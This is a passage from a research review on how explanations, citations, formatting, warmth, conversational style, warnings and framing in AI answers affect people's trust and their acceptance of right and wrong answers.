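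The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4, much as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Explanations seem to persuade people whether or not the answer is right, though perhaps somewhat more when it is right. That would make them a little more useful than extra length, which only raised confidence.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They called one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and reasoning traces 57% of the time, although they judged answers slightly more accurately with traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most answers that came with a trace they found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning, which a tidy summary of the same reasoning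 could remove.

### Finding errors in visible reasoning

In the moral-reasoning experiment by Park and colleagues, participants reported an error in 69% of explanations that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. Missing steps were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. An explanation can therefore look sound because the weak step in its argument has been left out.

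The way a chatbot lays out its reasoning can also make the reasoning look easier to check than it is. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented GPT-5's reasoning to 50 people in six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They planted a single error in some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it.

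Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but plain steps helped them more in noticing and locating errors. With the formats they preferred, people also reported more errors where the reasoning was sound, and they had high trust and little willingness to verify. A developer who chose a format based on users' stated preferences could pick one that makes errors harder to find.

*ReTrace* (2025) compared raw reasoning with two kinds of diagram, but its questions were too easy to reveal much. People judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly in every version.

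### Links that don't support the answer

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) quotes Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of four AI search engines, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Those systems are old, but the audit shows why researchers wanted to know how people react to citations that don't support the claim.

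Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports by far the largest experiment, with 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Participants rated Google's AI-written answers to nine search questions, mostly about public policy. Reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For seven of the questions, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust then fell by 0.02 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

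Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid, but they invalidated only one link per answer. Users might trust an answer less if all its links were invalid.

A more informative case was unplanned. Google's answer on how governments fight inflation included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links still significantly raised trust in this answer.

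Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address on mouseover. Some participants saw random citations, which were taken from other people's questions and unrelated to the answer. Average trust was 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones 0.13.

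The irrelevance of the random citations probably doesn't explain this difference. Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of answers, so both groups usually saw only the same bracketed numbers. To bring the overall average down by 0.26 points, random citations would have had to lower the rating of each checked answer by nearly three points, yet checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.6. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are. Li and Aral's experiment is the better guide, and its effect was small.

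### How often people open sources

In everyday use, people almost never open the sources behind an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of query, although browsing records can't prove that the summaries caused it. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking.

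Experiments find higher rates, probably because they ask people to judge the answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. Hover and click rates for references were below 25% for every chatbot, while satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. In *MetaCues* (2026), a study of 146 people, average click-through rates ranged from 21% to 27%, and prompts to think critically did not raise them significantly.

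Opening a source seems to help people when an AI is wrong, but they still usually answer incorrectly. In a study by Kim and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a link to a relevant page and 24% if they hadn't opened a link. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may reflect how careful they already were.

### Support that readers can check

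Links and explanations can let a reader check an answer, but they can also merely look like support. They help a reader judge an answer only if they would look different when the answer is wrong and the reader would notice the difference.

This can be put in numbers. Suppose that a feature, such as a link, appears with a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones. A reader who sees it should then revise the odds that the answer is right as follows:

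new odds = old odds × *r* ÷ *w*

If a chatbot attaches links to every answer, *r* and *w* are both 1, so a link doesn't help the reader judge whether an answer is right. Li and Aral's experiment showed links to randomly chosen participants, so the ratio was again 1, but the links still raised trust. That reaction was understandable, because participants didn't know the links were assigned at random, and outside an experiment a claim with a source may well be more reliable than one without.

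Li and Aral also added a line to some answers stating that a certain percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. They picked the number at random from either a high or a low range, so it carried no information. Low numbers reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of links.

Suppose a chatbot shows a link only when it finds a page that seems to support its answer. In this invented example, it finds one for 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, an answer with a link has an 89% chance of being right, compared with 42% for an answer without one. Readers would learn something from the presence of a link even if they didn't open it, much as they did from wording that matched the model's confidence.

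In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one of which was based on better material. The workers judged that answer more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. After the researchers added truthful notes about each answer's sources or coverage, the number rose to 165.

The size of this improvement is hard to interpret because some notes stated that the weaker answer had "no traceable origin", which made the expected choice fairly obvious, and because six workers supplied 60% of the data. Even with such blunt notes, people failed to choose the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Their comments show that they often preferred a weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical.

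Kim and colleagues' result for sources also depended on good links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cautions that junk or broken links would presumably not help. Better evidence also may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that linked each claim in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for it. They trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. Time pressure may have contributed, since several participants made few edits to the AI's output.

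### Headings, bold type and colour

There is little controlled evidence on visual layout. The available studies mostly measure preference or overall trust. A good test would show people the same right and wrong answers with and without headings, lists, bold type or charts, and record which answers they accepted.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons on Compar:IA, a French site where users vote between the answers of two AI models. Of all the formatting features, bold type had the strongest link with winning. After adjustment for the model and other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to winning about 54% of otherwise even contests. Answers with more bold type may also have been better in ways the adjustment missed, and people can vote for an answer because it is easy to skim without believing it more.

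Li and Aral ran an experiment in which they marked statements in green where a search had found similar content online, and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. People also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, so the colours don't seem to have made them read more closely. Because participants rated whole answers, the experiment can't show whether they doubted the orange statements in particular or trusted everything less.

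## Experiments and surveys on warm and conversational answers

Chatbots tend to sound friendly even when nobody asks them to. Yazan and colleagues gave one version of GPT-4.1 no instructions about tone, and people rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7. A second version, instructed to be warm and use emojis, scored 5.66. The experiment therefore compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one, and its results may not apply to a cold one.

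Friendly chatbots also tend to have other humanlike features. They answer the user's exact question as part of a conversation, and they may call themselves "I" or claim to be happy to help. Researchers often vary several of these features at once, although the evidence suggests they have different effects.

### How much warmth adds to trust

Kadambi and colleagues compared warmth with competence most directly. They analysed ratings from 115 people (average age 21) recruited from a university subject pool and the Los Angeles area. Each person chatted with Gemini 2.0 about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 participants, and its *cognitive empathy* (understanding someone's point of view) and *affective empathy* (sharing someone's feelings) for the other 57. Each trait had three levels, so each participant tried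 nine combinations, rating each one after two exchanges.

The table shows how much the average rating, on a 7-point scale, changed when a trait went from its minimal to its maximal level. "None" means no statistically significant change.

| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.5 | none |
| Usefulness | +0.5 | +3.0 | +0.9 | none |
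| Human-likeness | +1.3 | none | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Perceived warmth | +2.8 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Perceived competence | +0.4 | +3.0 | +0.8 | none |

Competence had a much larger effect on trust than warmth did, although people noticed both. The instructions changed perceived warmth by 2.8 points and perceived competence by 3.0. Trust rose by about 0.2 points for each point of perceived warmth and by about 0.8 for each point of perceived competence.

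Almost all of the gain in trust came from making the chatbot less cold. Going from medium to maximal warmth raised trust by only 0.06 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Participants noticed the difference, rating the maximally warm chatbot 1.1 points warmer than the medium one. If ordinary chatbots are already near the medium level, making them friendlier may do little to raise people's stated trust.

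The researchers' instructions for competence covered the content of the responses as well as their tone. The warmth instructions had a similar but smaller problem, because they listed trustworthiness and sincerity among the traits of a warm person and so partly directed the model to seem trustworthy.

The design may also have exaggerated the effects. Participants went through nine versions in a row and answered questions about warmth and competence after each one, which makes differences easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses a single chatbot. The study measured trust with a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?"

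Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth reduced frustration with a chatbot by 0.7 points on average, and they found no significant interaction between warmth and competence in ratings of human-likeness. These results, from their main tests, don't support their suggestion that a very friendly but incompetent chatbot seems less human and more frustrating. They also found no difference in trust between factual and personal topics, although people felt closer to the chatbot when they discussed personal ones.

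The researchers did not control whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether warmth affects how well people recognise errors.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied only the style of the answers. They generated neutral answers and had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Rewriting finished answers also avoids the loss of accuracy that training a model to be warm can cause.

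The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. For that question, the chatbot gave either the correct answer, "bottlenose dolphins", or a wrong one, "Asian elephants". Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

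The researchers estimated the effect of warmth in log-odds. The odds of agreeing are the chance that someone agrees divided by the chance that they don't, and an odds ratio of 2 means warmth doubles those odds. The ranges below come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect in log-odds | Odds ratio (95% range) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.9) | .030 |
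| Agreement when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.8) | .057 |
| Agreement with all answers | 0.47 | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.7) | .077 |
| Participant correct when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.3) | .347 |
| Participant correct on all questions | 0.18 | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) | .225 |

The study by Yazan and colleagues gives some evidence that warmth makes people agree more with a chatbot, but no good evidence that it does so only when the chatbot is wrong. They emphasise the increase for wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant. The estimated increase for right answers is almost the same size and only just misses significance at the usual .05 threshold. The two estimates differ by 0.06, far less than the margin of error on either.

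If warmth made people equally more likely to accept right and wrong answers, they would still accept more wrong ones. In an invented example, suppose people accept 75% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If warmth doubles the odds of acceptance for both, these rates rise to 86% and 67%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 19 even though the odds changed by the same factor. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, users would accept about ten more right answers and about two more wrong ones in every hundred answers.

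The study found no significant effect of warmth on the accuracy of participants' own answers. Participants could agree more often with the chatbot's wrong answers without becoming less accurate, because each question had four options and someone who rejected a wrong answer might have picked another wrong one. The ranges in the table are also wide enough to include a substantial loss of accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

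Two features of the questions limit how far the result applies. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and a friendly manner may matter more when the evidence is inconclusive. One question also had a second defensible answer. It asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the researchers counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, but they acknowledge that Estonia would be correct under a slightly different reading.

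Warmth did not seem to work by discouraging people from checking. It had no significant effect on whether participants questioned the chatbot, opened another AI tool or visited other websites. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 people consulted other websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots checked less.

Yazan and colleagues describe the influence as subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust. Four of the seven counted it against the chatbot. But failing to mention warmth in an open-ended answer is weak evidence that participants didn't notice it, and their ratings show that they could tell the warm version from the neutral one.

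Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was worse.

### Conversation compared with text on a page

An answer can be conversational without being especially warm. *The Decision to Verify* summarizes a study by Anderl and colleagues (2024), which found that people considered information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in the conversation. The second finding matters more because greater credibility could be harmless if people still noticed the errors.

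Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested how conversational style affects trust in a chatbot that gives false health information. Their 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The more conversational style made people trust the chatbot more.

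This result is worrying for health advice, but it doesn't show that people believed the ginger claim, because a chatbot's credibility can rise and still be low. Every answer was false, so the experiment also can't show whether the conversational style would have raised belief in true answers as much.

In a German experiment, 1,059 adults read accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The researchers attributed the text to either an AI chatbot or a human scientist, and showed it either all at once under headings or as a chat that unfolded gradually with typing indicators. People judged the chat more objective, its source more trustworthy and its information more credible. The chat format's effect on perceived objectivity was about as large as the scientist's advantage over the chatbot (standardised effects of 0.19 and 0.18).

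The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought a chat would make a machine seem less like an impartial instrument. They now suggest that a quick reply seems more honest because it leaves less time to craft something misleading. However, participants only watched the chat, and the static version also had a different layout, which may explain part of the effect.

The sunscreen experiment and the results of Liao and Sundar together suggest that conversational delivery raises belief in both true and false information. The comparison is loose because one study varied the wording and the other mainly the timing. An experiment that presented the same mixture of true and false health claims in both styles would test this better.

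It is also unclear why conversation has this effect. In their published abstract, Liao and Sundar attribute it to a weaker *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In an earlier conference abstract, which appears to describe the same experiment, they instead attribute it to social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone. Beliefs about machines alone don't explain the sunscreen result well, because the unfolding chat also helped the human scientist, who has no machine stereotype to overcome, with no significant difference between the two sources.

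### Warnings and checks

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a way to verify the answer would counteract the conversational style. Participants saw one of four versions of the assistant:

- no verification option;
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
- a button that checked the answer, which they could press if they wished;
- a button that they had to press before continuing.

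Pressing a button lowered the credibility of the false information, but the icon alone did not. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the choice.

People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so their lower ratings could partly reflect that scepticism. The group that had to press the button provides a better test of its effect, because it included people who would not otherwise have checked. But all the answers were false, so even this group's results can't show whether the button helped people spot errors or made them suspicious of everything.

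Checking helped less in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. About 72% of their participants visited at least one outside source, but warmth still increased agreement with wrong answers. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict greater accuracy. This is probably because the health assistant's button led straight to a check of the claim, whereas participants searching the web had to choose between contradictory sources.

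A second sunscreen experiment supports the finding that a passive warning achieves little. Among 508 German adults, a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be unreliable had no significant effect on the chatbot's trustworthiness or the credibility of its information. More than half of the participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen such a notice, but excluding them did not change the result. The information was accurate, so there was no error for the notice to protect them from, but the result shows that people can easily ignore a general disclaimer. Participants' existing attitudes towards chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings than the notice was.

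### "I", empathy and other signs of humanity

Warm chatbots seem more human, but the results of Kadambi and colleagues suggest that this is not why people trust them. In people's ratings, competence raised trust without making the chatbot seem more human, and affective empathy made it seem more human without raising trust.

Cognitive empathy raised both. However, going from minimal to maximal cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of that trait by only 0.3 points, while raising perceived competence by 0.8. The instructions for affective empathy raised perceived cognitive empathy by 0.5 points, more than the instructions for cognitive empathy did. People may have trusted the "cognitively empathic" chatbot more because its answers seemed better, which is a simpler explanation than that it seemed to understand them.

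Evidence on first-person wording is thin, and nobody has properly tested its effect across different tones. The warm answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment ended with the chatbot saying it would be "happy to dive in with you", but they also contained praise and emojis, so the effect of "I" can't be separated from the rest. Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment suggested that "I'm not sure" makes people warier of the AI in general, and "I" may likewise make confidence or enthusiasm seem like a statement about the chatbot itself.

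In *Empathic, humorous, and. . . trustworthy?*, Jonas and Taddicken had people in Germany rate a voice-based AI moment by moment as it explained science. Ratings of its trustworthiness dipped briefly after humour. Listeners rated empathic expressions as more trustworthy, but this effect was less conspicuous. In two of the four response patterns the researchers identified, people hardly reacted to humour or empathy. The researchers link the dislike of humour to cultural expectations that scientific information should be objective and neutral, so listeners elsewhere might respond differently.

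Outside experiments, a humanlike manner is only one of many influences on trust. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) surveyed 27 users of Snapchat's chatbot My AI over four weeks. Their trust depended on the chatbot's perceived ability, conversational behaviour, human-likeness and transparency, as well as on privacy worries and trust in Snapchat itself. The study was small and qualitative, so it can't show how much each influence matters. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people usually meet an unfamiliar chatbot with no company behind it to trust or distrust.

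### Tones that change ratings but not decisions

A chatbot's manner can lower trust without making people less likely to do what it asks. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes with an AI that asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. Each of the AI's eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive style, and emotional or rational reasoning. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

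People considered the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to give them slightly more money. The difference in donations was at the edge of statistical significance (p = .05) and explained about 1% of the variation. Overall, donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities (p = .07).

Across individuals, however, each additional point of trust went with about €0.97 more in donations. The experiment didn't show that a more trustworthy tone would raise more money. People inclined to give may also be inclined to trust whoever asks them, and a gloomy message may create sympathy for the cause while making the chatbot less likeable. Donating is also different from accepting a fact, because a person can give money to animals without believing everything the chatbot says about them.

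The study also shows how hard it is to change one aspect of tone without changing another. In a separate test, only about a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive versions as submissive. Genç and colleagues suggest that optimism itself conveys confidence. Warmth might do the same in answers to factual questions. If an enthusiastic "Amazing question!" makes the chatbot sound surer of its answer, some of the effect attributed to warmth would come from apparent certainty.

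Results also vary with the task. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) ran three experiments in which people made a judgement without any explanation, then with a neutral AI explanation, and finally with the same explanation in an assigned tone. Some people were assigned the neutral tone again, to control for the effect of reading an explanation twice.

In the first experiment, 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch fictional films. The tone of the descriptions (formal, authoritative, humorous or romantic) made no significant overall difference to the ratings (p = .18), but older people responded better to the formal tone and worse to the romantic one. One participant raised their scores because the romantic language was "richer and more expressive", while another found it "overdone" and lost interest.

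In the second experiment, 338 people gave their opinions on controversial questions, such as whether zoos should exist, and read arguments in favour. Tone had a significant effect regardless of people's age, gender or personality. In the third, 215 people used an AI's risk score to help predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and the effect of tone depended on the reader.

Tone may matter more for opinions because people can't settle them by looking something up. But these experiments involved many combinations of tone, task and personal characteristics, so some of the narrower differences are probably due to chance. The film and opinion tasks also had no right answers, so a change of mind there shows that tone influenced people, but not whether it helped or misled them.

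Rewriting a text in another tone can also change its claims. In one film description used by Okoso and colleagues, the neutral version gave only the director's name, while the formal version added that the director was "esteemed" and that the story would "captivate and inspire". A reader who then wanted to see the film more might have been responding to the praise rather than the formal tone.

### Whether the effects last

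Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions with an unfamiliar chatbot. Over months, people might stop noticing a friendly tone or become attached to it. They might also catch the chatbot making mistakes and start to find its cheerfulness irritating.

In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) surveyed active users of conversational AI in four waves, with 618 people in the first and 485 in the last. Within a given wave, how much people saw the AI as a social actor rather than a tool was indirectly linked to how credible they found it. The linking factors were how much they enjoyed using it, how intelligent it seemed and, in the first wave, a sense of social presence. Whether people mainly typed or spoke to the AI had no such indirect link to credibility.

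A link within a single survey wave might mean only that people who treat AI as a companion also tend to trust it. To look for change within individuals, Klein and Utz used a *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, which separates each person's usual level from their departures from it. The model tests whether, for example, someone who sees AI as more of a social actor than they usually do later finds it more credible than they usually do. They found no support for the proposed chain of effects over time.

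This weakens the idea that seeing a chatbot as a social partner gradually makes a person trust it more. It doesn't rule the idea out, because changes within a person may be small, or too quick for surveys spaced far apart to detect. The survey also recorded how people saw the AI they already used, without varying its tone, so it can't show how a warmer chatbot would have affected them.

Familiarity may even make chatbots seem less like people. *From Tools to Companions?*, a related study by Luther and Sarigül from the same institute, followed 1,007 people across six waves. Participants came to see AI more as a tool, although the researchers had expected them to see it increasingly as a social actor. Those who saw it as a social actor rated it more intelligent, but this link did not grow stronger over time. Participants' intention to use AI started high but declined. If part of a warm chatbot's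 appeal depends on people seeing it as a social actor, that part may fade with use, although the study did not test this directly.

Surveys of general attitudes towards AI are a poor guide to how people respond to a particular answer. In the two sunscreen experiments, whose participants roughly matched the German adult population in age and gender, most people had negative or undecided attitudes towards AI chatbots. Yet in the second experiment, those who read the chatbot's answer rated its credibility at 4.96 out of 7. Surveying a representative sample gives better evidence of how common an attitude is, but not of whether tone caused it.

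People can also become more accurate while an AI helps them but less accurate later when they work alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average during the AI-assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their accuracy without help had fallen by 15.3%. A single session would have shown only the improvement. The study did not vary warmth, and boredom with a repetitive task might explain some of the decline.

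How long a good first impression lasts should depend on how often people find out whether an answer was right. Suppose that a user starts with a belief about the chatbot's accuracy that carries as much weight as *m* checked answers, and then updates it after checking *n* more. If a warm tone raised the initial belief by *d*, the part that remains is

*d* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*).

With invented values of *m* = 10 and an initial advantage *d* of 10 percentage points, the advantage falls to 5 points after 10 checked answers and to 1 point after 90. But Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a source in an AI search summary in about 1% of visits. Someone who checked one answer in a hundred would read about 1,000 answers before the advantage halved. People also discover errors by acting on answers, so they may learn faster than this, especially about recipes or computer code. This would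 help less with history or long-term health, where a mistake may never become obvious.

The formula assumes that tone affects only the first impression. If each friendly answer makes people a little more willing to agree, experience with the chatbot may not remove the effect. To test which is true, researchers would need to give people either a warm or a neutral chatbot for several months and regularly measure how many of its right and wrong answers they accept.

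## Experiments on framing the same facts differently

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

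| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will (78%) |

The two certain options describe the same outcome, and so do the two gambles. On average, every option saves 200 people. Yet support for the certain option fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths.

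Critics object that "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. Someone could read it as "at least 200 will be saved", which is a better outcome than "400 people will die". Some of the reversal may therefore be a sensible response to an incomplete description.

The disease problem is an example of *equivalence framing*, in which a reader can work out each version from the other. *Emphasis framing* puts different true facts first or leaves some out. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to have a certain knee operation. With invented facts, it could answer in any of these ways:

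- Equivalent, positive: "Of 100 patients, 90 avoid a serious complication."
- Equivalent, negative: "Of 100 patients, 10 have a serious complication."
- Emphasis on benefits: "Most patients have less pain a year later, and many can play sport again."
- Emphasis on drawbacks: "Recovery takes about three months, and some patients need a second operation."

If the first two answers lead to different choices, the wording must be responsible. The last two give the reader different evidence, so it can be reasonable to react to them differently, but the reader may mistake a selection of the facts for all of them. Suppose that each benefit doubles the odds that the operation is worthwhile and each drawback halves them. Four benefits and four drawbacks cancel out, but a reader who sees only the four benefits would multiply the odds by 16 without having read anything false.

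The experiments below all vary emphasis, and many also vary emotional language. The 50-point swing in the disease problem is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the framing of AI answers affects people.

### Rewriting a news article

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite an article about local officials who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. The four versions used either neutral or emotionally intense language and presented either two perspectives or one. Political scientists confirmed that the versions differed as intended. Forty-five online workers read each version, another 45 read the original, and all of them rated what they read from 1 to 7.

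| | Biased | Trustworthy | Arguments imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, two perspectives | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one perspective | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional, two perspectives | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional, one perspective | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

None of these ratings differed significantly between versions, but emotional language did affect how people felt. On a 5-point scale, disgust was 2.62 after the original version and 3.36 after the emotional version with two perspectives.

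Participants rated the one-sided and two-sided versions of the article as equally imbalanced, with both averaging 5.40. Readers may not notice that a perspective is missing if they have never seen it. But many participants may also have paid little attention. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written comments for reasons such as being copied, off-topic or apparently written by AI. Participants also rated the articles as both fairly trustworthy and fairly biased. With only 45 people per version, the experiment could have missed small effects, so it is weak evidence that framing doesn't affect trust.

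The researchers then told participants that AI had altered the article and showed them the original. Trust fell by 0.26 points, although the paper's abstract describes a modest improvement. Because participants learned about the AI and saw the original at the same time, either could have caused the fall.

### An app that lets readers choose the framing

*News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) studied framing in a working news app. The app used GPT-4o to turn each Associated Press report into a "Regular" summary of about 300 words. GPT-4o then rewrote the summary to be more liberal, conservative, positive, negative or entertaining, less complex, or less opinionated ("Facts Only").

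To check that the rewrites still described the same event, the researchers compared them with the Regular version:

1. They extracted the factual claims from each version and used GPT-4.1 to pick out the core facts, such as who did what and why it matters.
2. They converted each claim into numbers that represent its meaning, and counted a core fact as matched if a claim in the other version was similar enough. They set the threshold using human judgements.
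3. A language model checked the unmatched facts again, in case the other version expressed them in very different words.
4. They compared dates, statistics and other numbers separately.

Across 59,092 article versions, step 2 matched about 82% of core facts in each direction, and step 3 raised this to about 96%. About 99% of the numbers matched.

The "More Positive" versions left out 8.7% of the core facts in the Regular version, compared with 3.5% for all rewrites. In the "More Negative" versions, 8.2% of core facts had no support in the Regular version, compared with 3.7% for all rewrites. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the automatic check, but the pattern suggests that rewriting in a more positive tone tends to omit facts, while rewriting in a more negative tone tends to add new claims.

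The check also allowed plenty of emphasis framing, because supplementary facts could vary. In one of the researchers' illustrative examples, a conservative rewrite says that inflation is still above its target, while a liberal one says that it is well below its peak. Even "Facts Only" can remove a claim along with an opinion. In another example, it reduces a sentence about reckless spending and unsustainable debt to saying that spending has increased the debt. "Reckless" is a judgement, but whether the debt is sustainable is partly a question of evidence.

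Readers did not always notice the framing. In blind comparisons with the Regular version, where guessing would give 50%, about 80% of raters correctly identified the more positive, negative, entertaining or simple text, and about 70% correctly identified the political and "Facts Only" rewrites.

### What readers chose

In the main experiment, 3,478 people downloaded the app and were paid to use it over ten days. About 1,500 of them could choose how it presented the news. The rest received a single version without a label and didn't know that other versions existed.

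When the choices included political rewrites, people spent 37% of their time on the Regular version, which was the default. Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version and Republicans 25% on the conservative one. Few people used the political options to see the other side's perspective. The "More Negative" version took up only 2% of reading time.

When "Facts Only" replaced the political options, readers spent 46% of their reading time on it and 18% on the Regular version. Chopra and colleagues conclude that most people want less opinionated news. People disagree about whether any wording is fully neutral, but these readers clearly wanted more neutral wording, as shown by what they read rather than by survey answers.

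The name "Facts Only" probably contributed to that version's popularity. People strongly preferred it when they could see its label and select it. Among people who received unlabelled versions and had no choice, it accounted for 21% of reading time after the payments ended, only slightly more than the 17% that an equal split between six versions would give.

People who could choose were more satisfied with their news, by 0.19 standard deviations with "Facts Only" and 0.09 with the political options. They also rated the app as more accurate, more trustworthy and of higher quality, although the core facts were nearly the same. Their knowledge of the news did not improve, and their political views did not become more or less polarised.

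People who received only the Regular, "Facts Only" or "Less Complex" version were about as satisfied as those who could choose, so having a choice may not be what made people more satisfied. The control group's average was lower because it included people assigned versions they liked less, such as the negative and conservative ones.

### Framing that nobody asked for

Models also frame information when nobody tells them to. *Why I Tried to Measure How AI Speaks* put ten questions in Italian on geopolitical and humanitarian topics to five language models, and classified the tone and framing of each answer. Some models usually wrote like journalists, while others favoured legal reasoning or a humanitarian perspective. Each model answered each question only once, and one person classified all the answers, so the differences could partly reflect chance or that person's judgement.

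In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 27 AI systems' summaries of BBC articles with summaries written by people. They counted a summary as framed if it steered the reader towards an interpretation, for example by assigning blame or using evaluative words. In one case, the human summary listed the kinds of meat that sellers in South Africa had passed off as burgers and sausages, while the AI summary described a "growing scandal" and didn't name the animals.

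Three OpenAI models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed. Pastorino and Moosavi then adjusted the results using 320 summaries that experts had labelled. Experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes, and considered 16.3% of the summaries voted "not framed" to be framed after all. If *j* is the share that the models voted "framed", the adjusted rate is

0.778*j* + 0.163(1 − *j*).

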